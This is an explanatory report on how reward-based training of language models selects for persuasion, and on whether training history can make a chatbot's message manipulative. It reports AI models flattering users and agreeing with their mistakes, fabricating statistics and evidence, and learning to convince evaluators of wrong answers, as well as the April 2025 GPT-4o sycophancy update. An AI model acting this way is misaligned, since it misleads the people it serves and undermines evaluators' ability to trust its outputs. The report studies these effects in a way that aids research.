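# From general approval to targeted persuasion: how directly language-model training rewards persuasive effect, and whether that makes the messages manipulative

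## What is the question, and which training methods does it cover?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then adjust them with rewards, which are numerical scores for the models' replies. The developer chooses what the score measures, such as a hired reader's opinion of the reply, whether the user came back the next day, or how far the user's political views moved. Some of these scores measure persuasion much more directly than others, and the more direct ones raise a worry that models will learn to influence people by improper means.

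Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her city should change its property tax, and she gets this reply:

> A tax on the value of land would be better than a tax on buildings. Taxing buildings discourages people from putting them up. A land tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land, and it would give the owners of empty plots a reason to build.

The argument is respectable but one-sided. For example, it leaves out pensioners with small incomes whose houses stand on expensive land. Four models with different training could each have written it word for word. The first learned from ratings of how helpful its replies seemed, the second from whether users kept coming back, and the third from how far readers' opinions moved. The fourth also learned from opinion change, but it was given information about each reader.

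Experiments can test what each kind of training teaches a model to write in general. A separate question is whether this reply, which is identical for all four models, could be manipulative when one model writes it but not when another does.

### How a reply comes about

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The result, a base model, continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the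 dates of his two terms and stopped.

A model can pick up rhetoric in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for anything, because web text is full of people trying to convince each other. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists this as one of three reasons why a model's output might look persuasive, along with direct reward for persuading and instructions in the prompt.

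Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but now it trains on example questions paired with good replies, so it learns to answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The model imitates these examples and receives no reward at this stage.

The following stage needs a score for a very large number of replies, far more than people could rate by hand, and this is the job of the reward model. A reward model is a second model that predicts the score that people, or a measured outcome, would give a reply. In the usual recipe, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and say which is better, and developers fine-tune a language model on those comparisons until it gives each reply a single number. The standard way to connect the numbers to the comparisons is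 the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two replies. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person would prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. The reward model only estimates those people's preferences, and its estimates can be wrong.

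The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began. They also tend to combine several rewards, and OpenAI attributes the model's final behaviour to the choice of reward signals and how heavily each one counts.

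Lambert contrasts this stage with supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model a specific reply to copy, token by token. Reinforcement learning instead grades the whole reply and leaves open how the model gets a good grade. This matters for persuasion because training can strengthen a tactic that nobody thought of or approved. For example, if flattery raises the score, the model will tend to flatter.

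Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, when the chatbot replies. In best-of-n selection, the system generates n candidate replies and sends the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the chatbot's weights. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, tried this on summaries and described it as a mildly optimized policy that requires no training. The optimization gets stronger as n grows, since the best of 400 candidates will usually score higher than the best of 4. The user sees only the selected reply, so for her the result is much like that of training.

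Selection strength is how hard a method pushes replies toward high reward, regardless of what the reward measures. Choosing the highest-reward reply from 400 candidates instead of 4 increases selection strength, and more reinforcement learning usually does too.

### What the four methods measure

Approval training uses ratings of how good or helpful a reply seems. Traditionally, the developer pays annotators to rate replies according to written guidelines. Users can also supply ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A rater could give the land-tax reply a high rating because she found it clear, even if she disagreed with it.

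Engagement training uses what users do in the course of using a product, such as continuing a conversation, returning, reacting or clicking. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples from the company's chatbot to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji. They mention that developers could use continued conversation and next-day return in the same way.

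This method is close to training on approval, since a heart is a kind of approval and Han and colleagues put thumbs-up ratings on the same list as return visits. This report treats it as engagement training because they chose the heart partly for its link to retention. Users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay active in their second week.

Attitude-change training here means training a model or selecting its replies by how far the replies move a recipient's stated view toward a set position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured this by asking UK adults how far they agreed with political statements before and after a chat with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 such conversations to train a reward model that predicted belief change at each turn. The system then generated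 at least 12 candidate replies per turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n selection using predicted belief change instead of the usual measure, approval.

The measurement can also come from a machine. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had one model play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, while a second model played the juror. After each of three exchanges the juror model reported a probability of conviction, and the prosecutor model learned by reinforcement from this reward:

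$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

The juror's probability is $\mu_0$ at the start and $\mu_3$ at the end, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for writing in the required format. If the juror starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.8, the prosecutor's reward is 0.7 plus the bonus. The reward is the same whether the prosecutor used the evidence on file or made up a witness. A reward like this, which depends only on the change in belief, apart from the format bonus, is an outcome-only reward.

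Audience-tailored training is attitude-change training in which the model or the reward also uses information about the recipient. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a version of this, with a personalised reward model that used each participant's starting attitude on a 0–100 scale, a written explanation of that attitude, and nine other facts such as age, gender and party. Participants supplied all of this information, along with their before-and-after opinions. Such a system might pick the land-tax reply for our user because she had mentioned the empty plots on her street.

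The four methods are roughly in order of selection specificity, which is how directly a training reward depends on persuasive effect rather than on other qualities of a reply. The ordering is an analytical device, not an established scale, and measuring specificity properly would take more care. Parts of the ordering are also uncertain. A chatbot can bring a user back with jokes, without persuading her of anything, while an annotator who rates an argumentative essay may in practice be rating how convincing it is. In those cases, a reward for approval would be more specific than a reward for return visits.

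The step from attitude-change to audience-tailored training also differs from the earlier ones, because it changes the information that goes into the reward but keeps the outcome the same. Real systems sometimes combine rewards. Han and colleagues gave their heart-emoji reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, so their models belong partly under engagement and partly under approval.

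### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers a working distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. It uses "persuasion" as a neutral, general term for influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion influences people through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

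The land-tax reply looks like rational persuasion on this test, though it is an imperfect example because it leaves out the pensioner. Jones and Bergen mention the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and shames the client about his body in the same conversation.

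Philosophers also dispute the definition itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts into three rough families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, often because the influence is hidden from her. But people usually know when they are being guilt-tripped or constantly nagged, and most people would still call these tactics manipulative. The second treats manipulation as trickery, which fits lies and false flattery but also doesn't easily explain nagging. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion. That covers nagging but leaves out quiet deceptions, so its supporters mostly claim only that some manipulation works this way. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover all the cases. The working distinction is good enough for sorting most messages, but it can't settle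 what manipulation fundamentally is.

### Why training history might matter

The test from El-Sayed and colleagues mostly concerns what a message does to its reader and by what means. The test would be hard to use to distinguish the four copies of the land-tax reply, because the words and the reader are the same each time. A process-based account could distinguish them, because it defines manipulation partly by how a message came about, not only by its content or effect.

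The idea is familiar from human cases. Two salespeople truthfully tell a customer that a car has an excellent safety record. One says it because the customer has small children and ought to know. The other says it because head office found that the line sells cars, and he would have said something else, true or not, if head office had found that it worked better. Some people will feel that only the second salesperson is manipulating her, although both told her the same true thing.

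With people, the difference seems to lie in what the speaker intends or cares about. But algorithms don't seem to have intentions, as Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* points out. One alternative is to look at a system's function. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* treats this kind of influence as non-accidental even when nobody intends it. Its approach belongs with Michael Klenk's indifference view, on which manipulators don't care whether their influence reveals reasons to the target. A language model's training history is an obvious place to look for such a function, since it records which effects of past replies caused the model to write as it does now.

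Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use the related notion of an incentive. Roughly, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. They note that a system may never learn to act on an incentive it has, and that a system with random weights could, by a very unlikely coincidence, produce the most manipulative message possible without any incentive. They also observe that a definition focused on impacts on people, rather than on the source of those impacts, would not emphasise incentives.

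"Taint" here means any manipulativeness that a message inherits from its training history. The graded view holds that taint increases with selection specificity, so the land-tax reply would have the least taint if it came from approval training and the most if it came from audience-tailored training. The threshold view holds that taint is either present or absent, depending on whether the training meets some condition. The no-inheritance view holds that training history never makes a message manipulative in itself.

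Someone who takes the no-inheritance view can still worry about training. Rewarding a model for changing minds might lead it to write manipulative messages more often, and Carroll and colleagues expect a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. Experiments can test whether training has this effect. They can't settle in the same way whether the land-tax reply is any worse for having come from one model rather than another, because its wording and its effect on the user are the same in every case.

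## How can one tell how specifically a training method selects for persuasion?

Training can make a model more persuasive even if nobody rewards it for persuading. If annotators rate replies only for clarity, the model will probably still become more convincing, because clear arguments tend to convince people more than muddled ones. A model rewarded for changing people's opinions will become more convincing too. So a rise in persuasiveness doesn't by itself show what the training selected for.

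### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have a distinction for this problem. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says that there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than individuals without it. Selection *for* a trait also requires that having the trait causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes in detail Sober's best-known illustration, a child's toy. The toy has four platforms with holes that get smaller from the top platform to the bottom one. It contains balls of different sizes and colours, and the smallest balls all happen to be green. If a child puts the balls on the top platform and shakes the toy, only the small green ones reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls and of small balls, but selection for smallness only, because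 a small red ball would also fall through and a large green one would get stuck.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when exactly the same organisms have two traits, natural selection cannot favour one for itself and the other only as a companion. Their example was the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that to say there was "selection for" a trait is to make a claim about causes, which experiments can test. A biologist could muffle the noise without affecting the pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see which change harmed the animals.

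The same distinction applies to replies. When annotators rate only clarity, there is selection for clear replies but only selection of persuasive ones, so persuasiveness is like the green colour. In attitude-change training, a reply that changes readers' attitudes more gets a higher reward, whatever its other qualities, so persuasiveness is like the size of the balls.

Approval training is harder to classify, because an annotator may rate the land-tax reply highly for its clarity or because it convinced her. If she rated it highly because it convinced her, the training selected for persuasion, even though the developer asked only about helpfulness and regardless of what the developer wanted.

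A test in Sober's style would use pairs of replies that are equally clear, accurate and polite but differ in how much they persuade readers. If the more persuasive replies got higher ratings, the ratings would depend on persuasion itself. Such pairs would be hard to write, because edits that make an argument more convincing often also make it clearer.

Selection specificity concerns selection *for* persuasion, meaning how far training rewards messages because they are persuasive. A fairly simple formula predicts how much more persuasive a model will become, and it requires knowing only about the selection *of* persuasive messages, meaning how far training favors them for whatever reason.

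### How a reward changes traits that it doesn't measure

The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With this penalty, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally the model as it was before this stage of training), and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best solution would put all its probability on the single reply with the highest reward. With the penalty, the best solution is

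$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reply's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and reply A has a reward one point higher than reply B, A becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to B as it was before. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the factor is about 7.4.

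The formula doesn't depend on what the reward measures. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes this point about training on human preferences and training on answers that a program can check, which differ only in where $r$ comes from. The formula also applies whether the reward measures hearts or changes of opinion. Real training only approximates the optimum because it doesn't work through every possible reply, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

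Now let $z(y)$ be any trait of a reply that one can put a number on, such as its length, or the number of points by which it would move a typical reader's opinion. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and stronger selection. The average of $z$ under the optimal model is

$$E_\lambda[z] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}\, z(y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}$$

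Differentiating this with respect to $\lambda$, using the quotient rule, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda} E_\lambda[z] = E_\lambda[r z] - E_\lambda[r]\,E_\lambda[z] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, z)$$

The covariance is positive when replies with above-average reward also tend to be above average in $z$. So as selection gets stronger, average persuasiveness rises while the covariance is positive and falls while it is negative. This result is a standard property of distributions with this exponential form. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the formula for the optimum and shows that the first derivative of the logarithm of the normalising constant is a mean. Differentiating again gives the covariance.

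The covariance also changes during training, because it describes the replies that the model currently writes. If ratings and persuasiveness are linked only because clearer replies do better on both, then training on ratings stops making replies more persuasive once the model writes clearly every time.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version for single training steps, and it turns out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of a trait from one generation to the next. If a step multiplies each reply's probability by a factor $\omega$, then

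$$\Delta E[z] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, z) + E[\omega\, \Delta z]$$

The last term covers changes in the trait of a given reply. It is zero for traits of the text, such as length or flattery, because they don't depend on which version of the model wrote the reply. Persuasive effect also depends on readers, so for that trait the term is zero only if readers react the same way throughout. When $\lambda$ rises by a small amount $\Delta\lambda$, the factor $\omega$ is roughly $1 + \Delta\lambda\,(r - E[r])$. Substituting this into the Price equation gives a change of $\Delta\lambda \, \mathrm{Cov}(r, z)$, which is the earlier result.

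Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on the answers. The questions had four options, so following suggestions is better than guessing blindly only if the suggestions are right more than 25% of the time.

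The sum of the covariances over training matched the measured change to within 0.033. This is good evidence that a reward for one thing can teach a model another, though the model was tiny and the trait was deference rather than persuasion. It doesn't show that anyone can predict such changes in advance. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes between two existing versions of a model, since a forecast would also require knowing how the covariance itself will develop.

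### A worked example

Best-of-n selection is easier to calculate with, and it is closer to Sober's toy because it keeps only one candidate. Reinforcement learning is more like an example Luque uses to argue that selection needn't be a filter. He imagines ten birds on an island with plenty of food, where one pair breeds faster than the others. The fast breeders' genes spread even though every bird leaves offspring. Similarly, reinforcement learning makes some replies more common relative to others, usually without eliminating any.

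Suppose the reward and persuasive effect of a chatbot's candidate replies to a prompt are both normally distributed, with correlation $\rho$. A reply with a reward $x$ standard deviations above average will then, on average, have a persuasive effect $\rho x$ standard deviations above average. The highest of 12 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the reply with the highest reward out of 12 raises persuasive effect by about $1.63\rho$ standard deviations on average.

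The table gives the average gain in persuasive effect, in standard deviations, for some made-up correlations.

| Candidates | Average reward of the best one | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 2.92 |

If the standard deviation of persuasive effect is 2 points on a 100-point opinion scale, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 candidates by the reward with a correlation of 0.9 would yield replies that move readers about 2.9 points further than a random candidate. The reward with a correlation of 0.1 would add about 0.3 points. If all the candidates were about equally persuasive, even a perfect correlation would add very little.

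With equal selection strength, the reward more closely correlated with persuasion always produces more of it, but a difference in strength can reverse the order. Selecting from 1,000 candidates with a reward whose correlation is 0.3 gives a gain of 0.97, while selecting from 2 candidates with a reward whose correlation is 0.9 gives only 0.51. The less correlated reward needs only 14 candidates to match that. So a chatbot whose developer selected strongly for approval could end up more persuasive than one whose developer selected weakly for attitude change.

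Stronger selection can make up for a poor correlation only to a limited extent, because the average score of the best of n candidates grows very slowly with n. At a correlation of 0.1, making up the difference would take roughly three million candidates.

Reinforcement learning fits the same pattern. If the traits are normally distributed, the covariance stays constant as $\lambda$ rises, and the gain in persuasive effect is $\rho \sigma_r / \beta$ standard deviations, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward. When $\sigma_r/\beta$ is 1.63, training to the optimum gives the same average gain as choosing the best of 12. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers some experimental support for treating the two methods alike. It reports that, as the budget of comparisons increased, gains in true reward followed the same growth curve under best-of-n and the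 exponential formula.

The assumption that traits are normally distributed matters most in the bottom row of the table. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses a case in which a reply's score is its true reward plus an independent error. If the error is normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. With some other error distributions, the expected true reward can fall as the score rises, because a very high score is more likely to come from a poor reply with a huge error than from a good reply with a smaller one. The best of 1,000 candidates is likely to have such a score, so the figures of 0.97 and 2.92 could be far too high for a real reward model.

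The correlation by itself also doesn't show how specifically a training method selects for persuasion. Ratings of clarity alone might have a correlation of 0.3 with persuasive effect, and so might ratings that partly record whether the annotator was convinced. Training on either kind would make the model equally persuasive in this example, but only the second kind would select for persuasion. One would still need the test with matched pairs to tell them apart.

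### Why the four methods don't form a single scale

The ordering from approval training to audience-tailored training combines four factors that can vary separately, one of which is how directly the reward depends on attitude change.

A reward's fit to a particular audience is a separate matter, because a reward can measure attitude change very well in general without measuring it well for an individual reader. Suppose half of the variance in a reply's effect is common to all readers and half is specific to each reader. A reward that captured the common half perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the effect on any one reader. Information about that reader could raise the correlation, but might also make the reply less convincing to other people. Audience also matters in approval training, since a model that learns to convince annotators may not convince users with very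 different backgrounds.

Selection strength can vary separately from both. In the formulas above, it is the number of candidates or the size of $1/\beta$ relative to the spread of rewards. For example, a developer can select lightly on measured attitude change or very heavily on thumbs-up ratings.

The remaining dimension is how the training limits the means of persuasion. Two developers might use the same measure of opinion change and the same 12 candidates, but one also penalises invented evidence. If honest candidates are nearly as persuasive as dishonest ones, both developers will get about the same average gain in persuasive effect, but their chatbots will write quite different replies. Limits on means should therefore be a separate dimension, particularly when the question is manipulation rather than how far opinions moved.

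The four dimensions give a partial order of the methods. One method ranks above another if it is at least as far along on every dimension and further along on at least one, with fewer limits counting as further along. If each method is further along on a different dimension, neither ranks above the other. Hackenburg and colleagues' personalised reward model ranks above their general one if everything else was equal, because the main difference was the information about the recipient.

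The general reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues is much harder to compare with the courtroom experiment of Wei and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitude change in people, which is a more direct measure of persuasive effect than a juror model's stated probability. But Wei and colleagues changed the prosecutor model's weights by reinforcement learning, which may have selected for persuasion more strongly than choosing among a dozen or so candidates. Without a common measure of strength, there is no good reason to rank either above the other.

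Putting all the methods on one scale would require giving each dimension a weight, and the weights depend on what the scale is for. Someone predicting how far opinions will move can use the correlation and the strength and mostly ignore limits on means, but those limits might matter most to someone who wants to know which model is more likely to manipulate. The formulas don't determine how many extra candidates would be as bad as dropping a ban on fabrication.

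### A yes-or-no test for incentives

Carroll and colleagues instead use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's decisions, the relevant features of its environment and its reward. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path of arrows leads from its decisions, through that thing, to the reward. With approval training, the path might go from the reply through the rater's beliefs to her rating. Carroll and colleagues think that training on human feedback likely creates an incentive to win approval by any available means. As a possible example, they mention earlier work in which models sound authoritative even when they are wrong, perhaps because that tone fooled their raters.

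The test only shows whether the diagram contains a path through people's beliefs or feelings, so it can't separate a reward with a correlation of 0.1 from one with a correlation of 0.9. Such a path probably exists for approval, engagement and attitude change alike. Carroll and colleagues do discuss differences of degree, but the diagram doesn't record them. For example, a system with little power over people has little to gain from trying to change them, and a recommender that optimises over many steps has more opportunity to get users addicted than one that optimises over a single step.

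The causal diagram helps show whether a reward depends on persuasion at all, which the covariance cannot do. A path in the diagram is a causal relation, like Sober's "selection for". If annotators rated only clarity and were unaffected by whether an argument convinced them, no path would run through their being convinced, however strongly their ratings correlated with it. The covariance would still help estimate how much persuasion would increase under that reward.

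The test gives an odd result for the courtroom experiment, though. The reward was based almost entirely on belief change, but no path ran through a human belief because no person took part in the training loop. One could treat the juror model as a stand-in for a person, but then the result depends on how one draws the diagram. Ordinary approval training has a milder form of the same problem, because a reward model usually scores the replies after the annotators have finished their work. Carroll and colleagues accept that the right diagram for a training setup is often ambiguous.

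Incentive is only one of their four criteria for manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm. In their sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This criterion is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, and they explicitly make no claim about a system's mind or moral status. Researchers disagree on how to measure intent. One proposal is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that maintains its influence on the person.

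Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. On their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. This definition of coercion seems too broad, because it would include nagging, and a person can nag without taking away anyone's options.

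They cite a definition of harm on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires comparing her views with those she would have developed otherwise, and people will disagree about which changes are for the worse. They also doubt that manipulation is always harmful. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on inertia, and some people would call that beneficial manipulation.

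Harm can't distinguish the four copies of the land-tax reply. Intent could distinguish them only if one model planned its effect on the user and another didn't, and we can't determine that from how the models were trained. Training history could matter more for covertness. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether a person needs to know about a system's decision procedure, its training process or merely its existence. If she needs to know about the training process, the same reply could be more covert for a user who doesn't know the model learned from measured changes of opinion than for one who read about it before asking her question.

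## What does training on general approval teach a model?

Approval training gives a model a high reward when a rater thinks its reply is good. Raters cannot always tell how good a reply is, and one they wrongly believe is accurate gets the same score as it would if it were accurate. The model can therefore increase its reward by making bad replies look good as well as by writing better ones, so approval training indirectly rewards persuasion.

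The reward depends on what the rater believes about the reply, and a reply can change that belief without changing her beliefs about the world, or the reverse. Suppose our user already thinks that a land tax would ruin her city, and the chatbot tells her she is right. She might press thumbs-up even though the reply didn't change her opinion. A reply that made a fair case for the tax and moved her opinion slightly might get a thumbs-down. A reply can also affect both beliefs. If the chatbot invents a study and a rater approves the reply because of it, she now has a false belief about the reply and probably another about land taxes.

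### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When the user questioned an answer, the assistants often apologised for mistakes they hadn't made, and Claude 1.3 did so on 98% of questions.

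To see whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers used 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and crowd-workers were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

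Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model from Claude 2's training on 266 misconceptions. It scored a well-written reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a tough test, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 candidates.

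Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't easily explain their mistakes. It seems more likely that good arguments for false claims convinced some of them.

Training on such a reward had mixed effects. Selecting the reward model's top-scoring response from up to 32 candidates made two kinds of sycophancy less common. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

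More recent work has weakened the idea that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that a model should agree with a user who is right. They graded how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human comparisons. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

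The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but not always. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. So what a model learns about agreement may depend a lot on who rates its replies and what the developer asks them to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would cause. They also warn that a model could learn to associate agreement in general with reward from users who were mostly right. Something like this happened in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where models trained on mostly correct suggestions also followed wrong ones.

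A similar problem can arise when a language model does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on instructions that emphasised 20 such values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions that emphasised their opposites. The effect was modest even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

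Sycophancy also varies widely among newer assistants. Across 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% when the models had no background information about the user.

### Convincing raters of wrong answers

A model can also win approval for its own mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator thinks it is correct, and the automatic score the model receives in training. They suspected that training, which raises the automatic score, would also raise human approval, with little or no gain in correctness.

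In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model built to imitate human judgments of such arguments or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

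Evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program, and were paid more for correct judgments. The table shows how much more often they approved outputs after training, and how often they approved wrong ones. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
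|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed with training. The question-answering models fabricated evidence both before and after, but evaluators found the evidence fabricated after training more convincing. For example, one model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models also contradicted themselves less and quoted passages selectively. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators had to depend on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

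Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary approval training teaches models to mislead people. During training on the question-answering task, the program cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passages, so it had no good way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Under these conditions, the model had little chance of learning to be right and could mainly learn to sound right.

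Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used the general reward model, but with a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the original result seems to have depended on other details of the setup besides the missing text.

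The critique also has gaps, because it tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become better at defending its mistakes. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since real raters often can't check everything, but a much weaker defence of a model that couldn't read the text it was answering questions about.

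The experiment still shows that approval training can make falsehoods more convincing when the model can't find the truth and the reward doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones, but its numbers aren't a good guide to how often this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues accept that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say the problem has already occurred in products that learned from user feedback.

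### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

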